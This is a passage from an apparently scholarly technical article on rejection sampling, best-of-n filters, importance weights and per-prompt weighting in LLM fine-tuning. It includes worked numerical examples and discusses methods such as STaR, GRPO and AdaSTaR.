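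More generally, if all the rewards for a prompt lie within a range of width S, the acceptance rate is at least exp(−S/β). A range equal to β guarantees 37%, and a range of ten times β guarantees only 0.005%. (Using one r_max for many prompts is valid, but the acceptance rate then varies with Z(x), which is the subject of the next section.)

### Rewards with no ceiling

A reward model's score can be any real number, so there may be no r_max. The target can still exist, provided that high rewards become rare under the base model faster than their weights grow. An exponentially distributed reward shows where the limits are. Suppose the base model scores above t with probability exp(−2t), which means the reward has density 2exp(−2r). Then

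Z = ∫ 2exp(−2r) exp(r/β) dr = 2 / (2 − 1/β)

and the integral is finite only if β is greater than 0.5. The variance of the weights involves exp(2r/β), so it is finite only if β is greater than 1. This leaves three cases.

| β | Z | Reward under the target | Variance of w/Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | Exponential, rate 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | Exponential, rate 1 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | Infinite | No target | Undefined |

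Exact rejection sampling with a fixed ceiling is impossible in every row because the weights have no maximum. At β = 0.5 there is also no target distribution to sample, because the tilt cancels the base model's decay and leaves a uniform density from zero to infinity, which can't be normalised. A developer could still get samples by clipping the reward, but the samples' average reward would depend on the clipping point. It would be 5.3 with a clip at 10 and 10.3 with a clip at 20.

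Training on every draw with weight w/Z, as Jiao and colleagues propose, needs no ceiling. The average gradient is correct whenever Z is finite and known, but its noise depends on the variance of the weights. By a standard rule of thumb, N weighted draws carry about as much information as N/(1 + variance) samples from the target, which is 89% of N at β = 2. At β = 1, very large weights keep turning up and disturbing the average, so its error shrinks more slowly than the usual 1/√N.

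In the three-reward example, the variance is 7.0, so 1,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about 125 target samples, compared with the 39 that rejection keeps. Weighting therefore makes better use of the draws when the weights are moderate, but rejection produces an ordinary dataset that works with any fine-tuning software.

### Why a finite set of strings is little help

Language models write strings of limited length from a fixed vocabulary, so the set of possible responses is finite. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) assumes this. If every response has a finite score, the scores have a maximum, and Z and the variance are finite for every β above zero. Exact rejection sampling therefore always works in principle.

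But there are so many strings that the bound may be useless. Suppose the exponential reward stops at 20, with β still at 0.5. Then Z is 40, so the target exists, and it is spread evenly over rewards from 0 to 20. Half of the target lies above 10, but the base model scores above 10 only about once in 485 million draws. Drawing one exact sample takes an average of e⁴⁰/40, or about 6 × 10¹⁵, draws.

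A developer would not notice the problem from the pool either. The median estimate of Z keeps rising with the size of the pool, from about 9 with a thousand draws to about 16 with a million, as it would if the reward had no ceiling. In practice, the reward's behavior over the draws a developer can feasibly make is what matters.

A developer can instead impose a bound. Dandapanthula and colleagues reweight a fine-tuned model to choose which outputs experts should label, and they limit in advance how far the reward may vary. The largest weight is then known, so rejection sampling is exact. They use rejection sampling in an experiment on clinical notes. For cases where it would need too many proposals to be practical, they suggest fine-tuning towards the reweighted distribution.

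### Capping the weights

A developer who doesn't need exact samples can choose a cap C for the weight w = exp(r/β) and keep each draw with probability min(1, w/C). *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) calls this quasi-rejection sampling. Responses with weights above the cap are always kept, but they end up rarer than in the target. Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most the target's probability of a response whose weight exceeds the cap. The low ceiling in the three-reward example was such a cap, with C = e². The bound there is 0.26, the target's share of reward-2 responses, and the actual distance is 0.21.

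In one of their tests, the ratio of target to proposal probability has no upper bound. The target is a Poisson distribution with mean 11 and the proposal is a Poisson distribution with mean 10, so the ratio grows by 10% with each additional count. The distance still fell below 0.0001 at an acceptance rate of about a quarter, because the ratio becomes large only where the target has almost no probability.

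The exponential reward shows how much the number of draws depends on the tail. To guarantee a distance of at most 1% from the target, a capped filter needs about 3.5 draws per sample at β = 2 and about 50 at β = 1, despite the infinite variance there. At β = 0.6 the target still exists, with Z = 6, but the same guarantee takes about 1.7 billion draws per sample, so a target can exist even when filtering is not a practical way to sample it.

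Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, ask how many draws any selection rule needs if it has to pick one of them and get within total variation distance ε of the target. When the density ratio never exceeds M, about M draws are enough for an exact sample with high probability. Without such a bound, the answer depends on what else is known about the ratio:

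- If the variance of w/Z is known, draws in proportion to variance/ε are enough, up to logarithmic factors.
- If only the KL divergence from target to base model is known, the requirement rises to about exp(KL/ε).
- If only the total variation distance is known, no number of draws guarantees an arbitrarily small error.

Their lower bounds nearly match, so capped rejection sampling is close to the best possible rule in the worst case. A particular target can need far fewer draws than the worst case. At β = 1 in the exponential example, the KL divergence is only 0.31 nats, and the KL formula gives around 10¹³ draws for a 1% error, but about 50 are enough.

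Part of the limit comes from the number of draws, n. A response can be selected only if it appears among the draws, which happens with probability at most n · π0(y), so no rule that picks one of them can make a response more than n times as probable as it was under π0. The three-reward target multiplies the probability of the best responses by 26. With 16 draws, any such rule can give them a probability of at most 0.16, while the target gives them 0.26, so the rule misses the target by at least 0.10.

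Eikema and colleagues use importance weights to estimate the error of a chosen cap from the draws. This check is useful, but it can't detect high-reward responses that never appeared. In the three-reward example with a cap at reward 1, 53% of 64-draw pools contain no reward-2 response, and all of these would give an estimated error of zero.

Estimating Z is harder than sampling. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, prove that when the variance is finite and ε is small, estimating Z to within a relative error ε takes a number of draws proportional to variance/ε². In the three-reward example, a standard error of 10% takes about 700 draws, while one exact sample takes 26. They also show that Z can be estimated whenever the target exists, even if the variance is infinite. For the exponential reward, their result gives a number of draws that grows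 like 1/ε² at β = 1, up to a logarithmic factor, and like 1/ε⁶ at β = 0.6.

### What thresholds and best-of-n actually sample

Most developers who say "rejection sampling" don't use the lemma. Xiong and colleagues warn that many papers use the term for best-of-n, which always keeps one response from each group. Anil and colleagues prefer such filters because exact rejection sampling has a low yield at small β, and they prove a lemma that identifies each filter's target. They apply that result to diffusion models for images and molecules, but it holds for any model that produces samples.

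Let A(y) be the probability that the filter keeps y, averaged over whatever other draws happen to be in the pool. By the same argument as before, the kept responses have the distribution

π0(y) · A(y) / E_π0[A]

This is a reward-tilted distribution for the reshaped reward β · log A(y). Every filter of this kind therefore has a well-defined target, although its reward may differ from the one the developer intended.

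If a threshold keeps the top fraction s of responses, A is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The target is then the verifier target with s in place of Z. The density ratio is 1/s for every response kept, whether it is the best one or barely clears the threshold, and the KL divergence from the target to the base model is log(1/s).

For best-of-n, let F(r) be the probability that a random response scores below r, and suppose there are no ties. A response is the best of n if the other n − 1 all score lower, so A = F^(n−1). The average of A is 1/n, because one draw in n survives, and the density ratio is

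n · F(r(y))^(n−1)

which never exceeds n. The reshaped reward is β(n − 1) log F. (Anil and colleagues have n log F in one remark, but their general formula gives n − 1.) Under the base model F is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-n the average of log F is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats. Keeping the top sixteenth of a large pool has the same yield but a KL of log 16, or 2.77 nats, because it never keeps a response below the cut-off. Best-of-16 sometimes does, when all sixteen responses in a group fall below it.

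Ties reduce the KL divergence, and Xiong and colleagues describe the formula as a usually conservative upper bound. With a verifier and a base model that is right half the time, best-of-16 almost always returns a correct response, but random tie-breaking keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. The KL divergence is therefore about log 2, or 0.69 nats, and no response becomes more than twice as probable.

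The rule that keeps the best K samples out of each group of M falls between the two filters. Its density ratio is at most M/K. When K = 1, it is best-of-n. When K = M, it keeps everything, so it applies no tilt. As M grows with K/M fixed, it approaches a threshold filter.

All these filters depend only on the ranking of the responses, so they need neither r_max nor Z. The density ratio is bounded by construction, so an extreme score can't dominate the dataset. But the filters ignore the size of the differences between rewards, as the three-reward example shows.

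| Filter | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 25.9 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 14.9 |
| Top 10% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 |

Best-of-16 multiplies the odds of reward 1 against reward 0 by 36, but the odds of reward 2 against reward 1 by only 2. An exponential tilt multiplies both by the same factor, exp(1/β), so no β reproduces best-of-16 in this example. For a continuous reward, best-of-n and the tilt agree exactly only if log F is linear in r, which happens when r_max − r is exponentially distributed with mean (n − 1)β.

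Soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), approaches the exponential tilt as n grows. Jiao and colleagues prove this for rewards between 0 and a finite r_max, but the upper limit isn't necessary. If rewards are never negative, the average weight of the n draws is at least 1 and converges to Z, so a finite Z is enough. A finite Z doesn't determine how large n must be, and any selection rule can still raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n.

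Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, find a related weakness in best-of-n when the reward model is imperfect. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n can be optimal when the largest density ratio is bounded, but lacks tight guarantees when only the ratio's average under the distribution one wants to match is bounded. In the three-reward example, the largest ratio is 26 and the average is 8. Heavy-tailed reward errors make large ratios even more dangerous, as a later section explains.

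The lemma also shows how much removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues' filter does, changes the target. If a filter keeps one copy of each distinct solution, a solution with base probability g gets a share proportional to its chance of appearing at least once in M draws, 1 − (1 − g)^M. With 100 draws, solutions with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.01 get shares in the ratio 1.6 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. Anil and colleagues deliberately flatten the distribution this way when they generate molecules, to stop the model from collapsing onto a few structures.

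### Weighting by the reward itself

Some training methods multiply each response's gradient by the reward instead of its exponential. For small values of r/β the two nearly coincide, because

exp(r/β) = 1 + r/β + (r/β)²/2 + …

and the terms after r/β are then negligible. If r/β is never more than 0.1, the weights 1 + r/β are within 0.5% of the exponential ones. In the three-reward example at β = 0.5, r/β goes up to 4, and the linear weights are 1, 3 and 5 where the exponential ones are 1, 7.4 and 54.6. The linear weights would give reward-2 responses a share of 0.04 instead of 0.26.

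However, the approximation applies to the weight 1 + r/β, and a method that weights by r alone leaves out the 1. Such a method still approximates an exponential tilt with β = m if all rewards are positive and close to their average m, because r/m is then close to exp((r − m)/m). The spread of rewards therefore has to be small compared with this implied β. For example, weighting by rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 is close to a tilt with β = 1, which gives relative weights of 0.905, 1 and 1.105.

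When samples are weighted by raw reward, the zero point of the reward scale determines the strength of the tilt, and so in effect sets β. Adding 10 to every reward in the three-reward example changes the linear weights from 0, 1 and 2 to 10, 11 and 12, which leaves the weighted distribution close to the base model. The exponential tilt stays the same because the added constant cancels against Z.

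The approximation isn't needed when the reward takes only two values. Since exp(1/β) can equal any ratio above 1, any pair of positive weights that favours correct responses is an exponential tilt for some β. Weights of 0 for incorrect responses and 1 for correct ones give the verifier limit.

### What decoding settings remove

Everything so far assumes that the candidates come from π0 itself. Developers often change how the model samples, and the filter then works on the altered proposal, q. With a verifier, the kept responses follow

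q(y) · r(y) / Z_q

where Z_q is the acceptance rate under q. Three common settings change the target in different ways. Lowering the decoding temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable at each step. Nucleus sampling (also known as top-p sampling) keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level, discards the other tokens and rescales. The extreme case is greedy decoding, which STaR uses.

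The four-response example from the previous section shows all three. The base model gives the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the verifier accepts responses 2 and 3. For simplicity, each response is a single token.

| Decoding | Acceptance rate | Response 2 | Response 3 | Share of target removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
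| Nucleus, level 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Greedy | 0 | – | – | 1 |

Temperature changes the relative probabilities of responses but leaves every response possible, so weighting each kept response by π0(y)/q(y) restores the target in principle. For a long response, this ratio is a product over hundreds of tokens, and its variance can be as much of a problem as the variance of the reward weights. Sampling at temperature 1 is simpler.

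Nucleus sampling and greedy decoding give some responses zero probability, so no weighting of the samples can recover them. Eikema and colleagues prove more generally that when the proposal can't produce part of the target, raising the cap lowers their error bound only as far as the share of the target's probability that the proposal misses.

The missing share can be large for long responses even when each cut is small. If the base model samples a token that nucleus sampling would discard 1% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, a 200-token response avoids all such tokens with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The other 87% or so of the base model's probability is on responses that nucleus sampling never produces. Many of these differ from a response it can produce only by an unusual word, so the loss of distinct solution methods may be much smaller. Rare tokens can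 also be mistakes, and discarding those raises the acceptance rate.

The responses that survive don't keep their relative probabilities either. Each step divides the probabilities of the kept tokens by their sum, which varies from step to step. A developer could correct for this by accepting each response with probability equal to the product of these sums, which is π0(y)/q(y) and never exceeds 1. In the example, this correction accepts 13% of the draws, the same share that would survive sampling from π0 and discarding every response containing a cut token. It therefore saves no draws compared with ordinary sampling from π0, which also covers the responses that the nucleus leaves out.

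## What happens when the normalising constant is left out?

For any single prompt, filtering with a verifier samples from the correct target distribution. But the normalising constant Z(x) differs from prompt to prompt, and developers usually fine-tune on the pooled accepted responses from all prompts without dividing by it. The prompts that the base model already answers well then supply most of the training data.

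### Each prompt counts by its acceptance rate

Write p_x for the target on prompt x, and suppose the developer draws the same number of responses for every prompt. The expected loss per draw on prompt x is

−E_π0[r(x,y) log π_θ(y|x)] = −Z(x) · E_p[log π_θ(y|x)]

because a share Z(x) of the draws passes the verifier, and those that pass follow p_x. The average −E_p[log π_θ(y|x)] differs from the forward KL only by a constant. Summed over prompts, pooled training therefore minimises

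Σ_x Z(x) · KL(p_x || π_θ)

Suppose an easy prompt has an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a hard one has a rate of 0.05. The easy prompt's divergence then counts 18 times as much as the hard prompt's, and about 95% of the accepted responses come from the easy prompt.

In Zhou and colleagues' gradient formula, the factor Z(x) is the reference model's accuracy, and they conclude that rejection-sampling fine-tuning is biased towards easier questions. They describe the bias as previously unnoticed, although Singh and colleagues had already mentioned the imbalance in ReST-EM. Zhou and colleagues' method treats questions more evenly and beats its baselines, but it also generates the reasoning differently, so we can't tell from the gains how much the weighting matters.

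Graded rewards can produce much larger differences between prompts, even where every Z(x) is finite. Suppose a reward model scores every response to one prompt 2 points higher than the corresponding response to another. The two targets are the same, but at β = 0.5 the first prompt's Z is e⁴, or about 55, times as large. A filter with one r_max for all prompts therefore keeps about 55 times as many responses to the first prompt as to the second. Using a separate r_max for each prompt removes this offset.

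Zhou and colleagues also derive the weight for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). This reinforcement-learning method samples a group of responses to each prompt from the learner, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a 0/1 reward and a learner with accuracy Z on the prompt, the standard deviation is √(Z(1−Z)). Plain reinforcement learning puts a weight of Z on the local forward KL, so GRPO's weight is

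Z / √(Z(1−Z)) = √(Z/(1−Z))

This is 3 for the easy prompt and 0.23 for the hard one, a ratio of 13 to 1.

Whether GRPO favours easy prompts depends on how the methods are compared. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them by the weight they put on the gradient of accuracy. By this measure, plain reinforcement learning gives every prompt a weight of 1, while GRPO gives each prompt a weight of 1/√(Z(1−Z)), which is 3.3 for the easy prompt and 4.6 for the hard one. GRPO therefore gives the hard prompt more influence than plain reinforcement learning does, but less than weighting the divergences equally would.

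### When the weighting matters

If the learner can fit every prompt separately and training runs to convergence, the weights make no difference. Each divergence reaches zero at π_θ = p_x, and a sum of zeros is zero under any positive weights. (No reweighting can help a prompt with Z = 0.)

With limited training, the weights determine which prompts improve first. If the learner has one logit for each prompt, which sets its accuracy J on that prompt, the gradient of the forward KL has size 1 − J. At the start, this is 0.1 for the easy prompt, where the learner is already 90% accurate, and 0.95 for the hard one. Multiplying by Z gives 0.09 and 0.0475, so the easy prompt's update is only about twice as large, despite the 18-to-1 weighting.

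The gap then widens. If training takes very small steps and stops when the easy prompt reaches 95% accuracy, the hard prompt will have gone from 5% to 8%. With equal weights, it would have reached 86% by the time the easy prompt got to 95%.

Shared parameters can make the effect permanent. Suppose a single parameter sets both prompts' logits, so that raising the easy prompt's logit lowers the hard prompt's by the same amount. No value of the parameter is best for both prompts, so their weights in the objective determine the compromise.

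| Training objective | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.475 |
| Pooled filtering, weights 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.946 | 0.026 | 0.486 |
| Equal weights | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Expected accuracy | → 1 | → 0 | → 0.5 |

Pooled filtering lowers accuracy on the hard prompt below its level before training. Equal weights prevent this drop, but average accuracy then falls below the base model's. This example is a worst case, since practice on easy problems often helps with hard ones.

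### Accuracy or its logarithm

In this example the forward KL is −log J, so the equal-weights row maximises the average of log J. The expected-accuracy row maximises the average of J itself.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* sets the two objectives side by side. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of J, and maximum likelihood would maximise the average of log J, whose gradient is ∇J/J. Dividing by J puts more weight on prompts where success is rare. The logarithm also has the expansion

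log J = −[(1−J) + (1−J)²/2 + (1−J)³/3 + …]

where (1−J)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. The first term corresponds to single-attempt accuracy, so reinforcement learning on expected accuracy optimises only the first-order part of the likelihood. The later terms correspond to pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and they matter most when J is small.

The right objective depends on the purpose. If a user gets one attempt per question and only the number of correct answers matters, average accuracy is the natural measure. An improvement from 45% to 90% on one prompt then counts nine times as much as an improvement from 5% to 10% on another. With the logarithm, the two count equally because each doubles the accuracy. The logarithm suits a developer who wants to preserve rare successes, perhaps because later training or repeated sampling can build on them.

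The Z(x) weighting is partly justified, because on the first step pooled filtering follows the gradient of average accuracy. After that, its weights stay at the base model's acceptance rates, whereas the weights in plain reinforcement learning change with the learner's accuracy. If accuracy on the hard prompt rises to 80%, reinforcement learning weights that prompt's local divergence by 0.8, while filtering on samples from π0 still weights it by 0.05.

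### One response per prompt

A cheap way to even out the weights is to sample each prompt until a response passes, up to a limit of M tries, and keep only that response. Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, describe this procedure, although they run it only with M = 1. The first response to pass is an exact draw from p_x, and the chance of getting one is

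1 − (1−Z)^M

which replaces Z as the prompt's weight.

| Limit, M | Weight of easy prompt | Weight of hard prompt | Ratio | Hard prompt yields nothing | Average draws on hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 95% | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 5.4 | 81% | 3.7 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 44% | 11.2 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 4% | 19.2 |

The ratio is an average over many pools. In any one pool with M = 16, the hard prompt has either one response or none, and 44% of the time it has none. If the developer trains on a single fixed pool, almost half the prompts at this difficulty are missing from training.

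STaR's greedy decoding is more extreme, because each question has a weight of either 1 or 0 before any hint. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) criticise STaR for the severe bias across difficulty levels that this causes.

### Dividing within each prompt

A developer can draw N responses per prompt and average the gradients of all those that pass, rather than keeping only one of them. If at least one passes, this average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient under p_x, and if none pass, the prompt contributes nothing. The prompt's expected weight is therefore 1 − (1−Z)^N, the same as when one response is kept, but the gradient estimate is less noisy.

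This is self-normalisation, because Z is estimated from the same sample. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves the result for samples from the learner and shows that the expected gradient is exactly the pass@k series above, cut off after N terms. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise. The objective is expected accuracy when N = 1 and approaches the logarithmic objective as N grows. *ANCORA* (2026) expresses the bias in the form used here, as multiplication by the probability of at least one success.

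For a 0/1 reward, self-normalisation changes only the weight of each prompt and leaves the proportions among its correct responses right. With graded rewards, it also changes the target within a prompt. Dividing each draw's weight w by the sum of all N weights is equivalent, on average, to soft best-of-n, so the same limits apply. A single draw always has weight 1, whatever its reward, so there is no tilt, and with a few draws the tilt is too weak.

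Yao and colleagues prove that dividing the summed gradient of the accepted responses by n · Z, where n is the number of draws, gives an unbiased estimate with equal weights on all prompts, but this correction adds noise. With 16 draws per prompt, each accepted response has a weight of 0.07 for the easy prompt and 1.25 for the hard one, so one lucky success on a hard prompt can dominate a small batch. The hard prompt's total weight averages 1, but its standard deviation is 1.09, compared with 0.08 for the easy prompt.

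The developer also has to know Z. Kruszewski and colleagues need Z for each prompt when they average the forward KL evenly over prompts. Estimating Z from the same draws as the gradient leads back to self-normalisation. Separate draws avoid this, but they may contain no successes, in which case the estimate is zero and dividing by it is undefined.

Dividing by the larger of Z and a lower limit z_min prevents the worst cases, and gives a prompt the weight min(1, Z/z_min). With z_min = 0.1, the weight is 1 for the easy prompt, 0.5 for the hard one, and 0.1 for a prompt with an acceptance rate of 1%. Self-normalisation with N draws behaves roughly like a lower limit of 1/N, because it gives a prompt the weight 1 − (1−Z)^N, which is close to NZ when NZ is small and close to 1 when NZ is large.

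### Where to spend the draws

Drawing more responses can add information about a prompt that has produced only one correct response, which reweighting can't do. The simplest rule is an equal quota, which means sampling every prompt until it has m correct responses. Yao and colleagues attribute this design to Tong and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to build a mathematics dataset from a fixed model. All prompts then have equal weight, and every kept response is an exact draw from its target. Each prompt takes m/Z draws on average, so a quota of four takes 4.4 draws on the easy prompt, 80 on the hard one and 4,000 on a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.1%. Sampling would never end on a prompt that the model never solves, so a quota needs a limit on draws, which brings back some of the bias.

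Capping the number of responses per prompt, as ReST-EM does, requires no extra sampling. With 32 draws and a cap of ten, the easy prompt would contribute ten responses and the hard one 1.6 on average, a ratio of about 6 to 1.

Yao and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed number of draws among prompts to minimise noise in the total gradient. They bound the variance from a prompt by G²/(nZ), where G measures the typical size of an accepted response's gradient. The sum of these bounds is smallest when n is proportional to G/√Z. If G is the same for both prompts, the hard one should get 4.2 times as many draws as the easy one, whereas a quota would require 18 times as many.

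This rule would still spend heavily on prompts that are nearly impossible or have a wrong reference answer. They therefore add a penalty, and the allocation becomes

n ∝ G / √(Z + α/Z^(β′−1))

with α = 0.001 and β′ = 2 in their experiments. (They write β for the exponent, which has nothing to do with the tilt temperature.) For equal G, the number of draws peaks at an acceptance rate of about 3% and then falls. The hard prompt gets 3.6 times as many draws as the easy one, while a prompt at 0.1% gets slightly fewer than the easy one.

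The allocation doesn't equalise the weights by itself. Even with 3.6 times the draws, the hard prompt yields only a fifth as many accepted responses, so the developer also has to average within each prompt, as their general algorithm does.

Yao and colleagues' method, GVM-RAFT, first draws N′ pilot responses per prompt to estimate Z and G, then allocates the main budget. If the pilot contains no successes for a hard prompt, the formula allocates nothing to that prompt. At an acceptance rate of 5%, this happens 66% of the time with 8 pilot draws and 19% of the time with 32. Yao and colleagues likewise observed that larger pilots shift the budget towards harder prompts.

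Yao and colleagues tested the allocation on RAFT++, a version of RAFT that adds importance weights and clipping. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.4% to 39.6%. For the 7-billion-parameter model it barely changed (49.06% and 49.13%), although they report faster convergence. For the smaller model, they report a speed-up of about 2 times with 8 draws per prompt and 4 times with 32. However, they count only update steps and leave out the pilot, which in these runs was as large as the main budget, so the speed-up in total computation is smaller.

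### Favouring hard prompts directly

*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly STaR trains on different questions. Over the first ten rounds on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the model trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance also persisted. Averaged over six datasets, 72% of the least-trained quarter of questions and 91% of the most-trained quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later.

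AdaSTaR changes the order in which the model attempts the questions. It keeps them in a queue, starting with those sampled longest ago, and breaks ties by putting the question with the lowest success rate at its last attempt first. In each round, the model works through the queue until it has enough correct responses for a batch. Keeping these records adds almost no overhead, because STaR already generates and checks the responses.

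A second rule brings back easier questions while the model is weak. After each round, AdaSTaR updates the records of only a fraction α² of the sampled questions, starting from the front of the queue, where α is the training accuracy. The rest keep their old records and are likely to come up again in the next round. At 50% accuracy, they make up three quarters of the sampled questions.

AdaSTaR had the highest accuracy on all six datasets, though it tied with other methods on GSM8K. On average, it used 58.6% less training computation than the most accurate baseline on each dataset. Its average accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 75.9% for the version of STaR it builds on.

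We learn more about the weighting from the test without the second rule. Training became the most even of all the variants, but average accuracy fell to 68.3%. Most of the drop came from CLadder, a causal reasoning dataset, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. The average across the other five datasets fell by only 0.7 points. So the evidence that even training is harmful comes mainly from CLadder, but there is no sign that even training helps on its own.

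Koh and colleagues suspect that favouring hard questions lowers the quality of the reasoning in accepted responses. When they used GPT-4o to check samples of 100 accepted responses on four datasets, favouring hard questions raised the rate of flawed reasoning behind correct answers by 9% on average. Any method that gives hard prompts more weight runs this risk. If 2% of a prompt's responses reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and 3% reach it through sound reasoning, two fifths of its accepted responses are flawed. Weighting by Z(x) keeps the influence of such prompts small, and equal weighting increases it.

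### Length averaging

Weights can also enter through the loss function. Some training losses divide a response's summed log-probability by its number of tokens, |y|, including the RAFT++ and GRPO losses that Yao and colleagues give. Each response then has a weight of 1/|y|, and the learner fits

p(y|x)/|y|, renormalised

instead of p. Two correct solutions with equal probability under the target, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, end up with shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

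Length averaging also changes the weights between prompts. If solutions to the easy prompt take 100 tokens and those to the hard prompt take 400, the ratio of the easy prompt's weight to the hard prompt's under pooled filtering rises from 18:1 to 72:1. Dividing the summed loss of a whole batch by the batch's total number of tokens avoids the problem, as long as batches are large enough for that total to be nearly constant. With one response per batch, this is the same as length averaging.

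### Removing duplicates

Deduplication flattens the proportions among correct solutions, as the previous section calculated, and it also changes how much each prompt counts. If the developer keeps one copy of each distinct solution from M draws, a prompt's weight is the expected number of distinct correct solutions,

Σ_s [1 − (1−g_s)^M]

where g_s is the base model's probability of solution s. Suppose the easy prompt has one correct solution, with probability 0.9, and the hard prompt has five, with probability 0.01 each. With 100 draws, the easy prompt contributes one response and the hard one 3.2. The 18-to-1 ratio in favour of the easy prompt has become 3.2 to 1 in favour of the hard one.

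As M grows, each prompt's weight approaches the number of different correct solutions that the base model can produce, and the target becomes uniform over them. That number depends on what the developer counts as different. Removing exact copies of long responses changes little, while comparing lists of equations, as Yuan and colleagues do, merges many responses into one. Comparing equations also gives rare solutions more weight regardless of quality, including faulty derivations that happen to reach the right answer.

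## What does the model learn from rationales written with the answer in view?

If the base model never solves a prompt, reweighting its samples can't supply a correct rationale to train on. STaR sometimes can, by having the model try again with the correct answer in view, a step Zelikman and colleagues call rationalisation. This adds hard prompts to the training set, but the rationales for them come from a different distribution, one conditioned on the answer, and the model trains on them with the answer removed from the prompt.

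### The posterior over rationales

Split a response into a rationale z and a final answer, and write a for the correct answer. The dataset contains the question and a but not z, so z is a latent (hidden) variable. The base model gives the correct answer with probability

Z(x) = Σ_z π0(z|x) · π0(a|x,z)

which is the acceptance rate. By Bayes' rule, the posterior over rationales, meaning their distribution given that the answer comes out right, is

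π0(z|x,a) = π0(z|x) · π0(a|x,z) / Z(x)

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the answer as part of the rationale, for example as its last line. Then π0(a|x,z) is 1 or 0, and the posterior is the base model restricted to accepted rationales. This is the verifier target p from the earlier sections, so filtering the model's own random attempts samples the posterior exactly. Yao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both derive rejection sampling for reasoning this way.

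Phan and colleagues also show why the posterior is a useful thing to train on. For a learner π_θ,

∇log π_θ(a|x) = E[∇log π_θ(z|x)], with z drawn from π_θ(z|x,a)

so a gradient step on samples from the learner's own posterior raises the total probability of the correct answer, summed over every rationale that could lead to it. (The next section covers what this guarantees over repeated rounds.)

### What the hint changes

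Putting the answer in the prompt is different from conditioning on it in Bayes' sense. The posterior contains the rationales that the model writes without a hint and that reach the correct answer, in their original proportions. A hinted model writes its rationale from a question with the answer already marked, so it can work backwards from that answer. We write q(z|x,a) for its distribution over rationales.

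Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating hinted rationales as an off-policy estimate of expected accuracy, with the hinted model as the proposal, but their algorithm doesn't weight the rationales to correct for the change of proposal. Lee and colleagues argue that a filter can stand in for the posterior because every posterior sample has the right answer. The filter restricts the training set to rationales that reach the right answer, but it doesn't ensure that each one appears as often as it would under the posterior.

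Suppose the developer draws one random attempt and, if it fails, one hinted attempt. A correct rationale z then enters the training set with expected frequency

π0(z|x) + (1 − Z) · q(z|x,a)

If hinted attempts succeed 90% of the time, the easy prompt from the previous section (Z = 0.9) contributes 0.99 rationales per round and the hard one (Z = 0.05) contributes 0.905, which nearly removes the 18-to-1 imbalance. But 94% of the hard prompt's rationales are now hinted, compared with 9% of the easy prompt's, so the hint changes the target most on the prompts that most needed more data.

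### The missing weight

An average over the posterior can be rewritten as an average over hinted samples:

E_p[∇log π_θ(z|x)] = (1/Z) · E_q[r(z) · (π0(z|x) / q(z|x,a)) · ∇log π_θ(z|x)]

where r(z) is the verifier's reward. Each accepted hinted rationale therefore needs the weight π0(z|x)/q(z|x,a), and STaR gives all of them a weight of 1. The weight is cheap to calculate, because the developer only has to score the finished text twice, once with the hint in the prompt and once without.

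A rationale that the model would hardly ever write unaided gets a weight near zero, which causes no numerical trouble. Large weights come from correct rationales that the hint makes less likely. If π0(z|x) ≤ B · q(z|x,a) for every correct rationale, the weight never exceeds B. By the rejection-sampling lemma, the developer can then keep each accepted hinted rationale with probability π0/(Bq), and the rationales kept are exact posterior samples.

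The yield is Z/B, compared with Z for unaided attempts. The hint therefore saves draws in exact sampling only if B is below 1, which requires it to make every correct rationale more probable. The ideal proposal is the posterior, for which B equals Z and every draw is accepted. Zhou and colleagues prove that this proposal also minimises the variance of a weighted estimate of accuracy.

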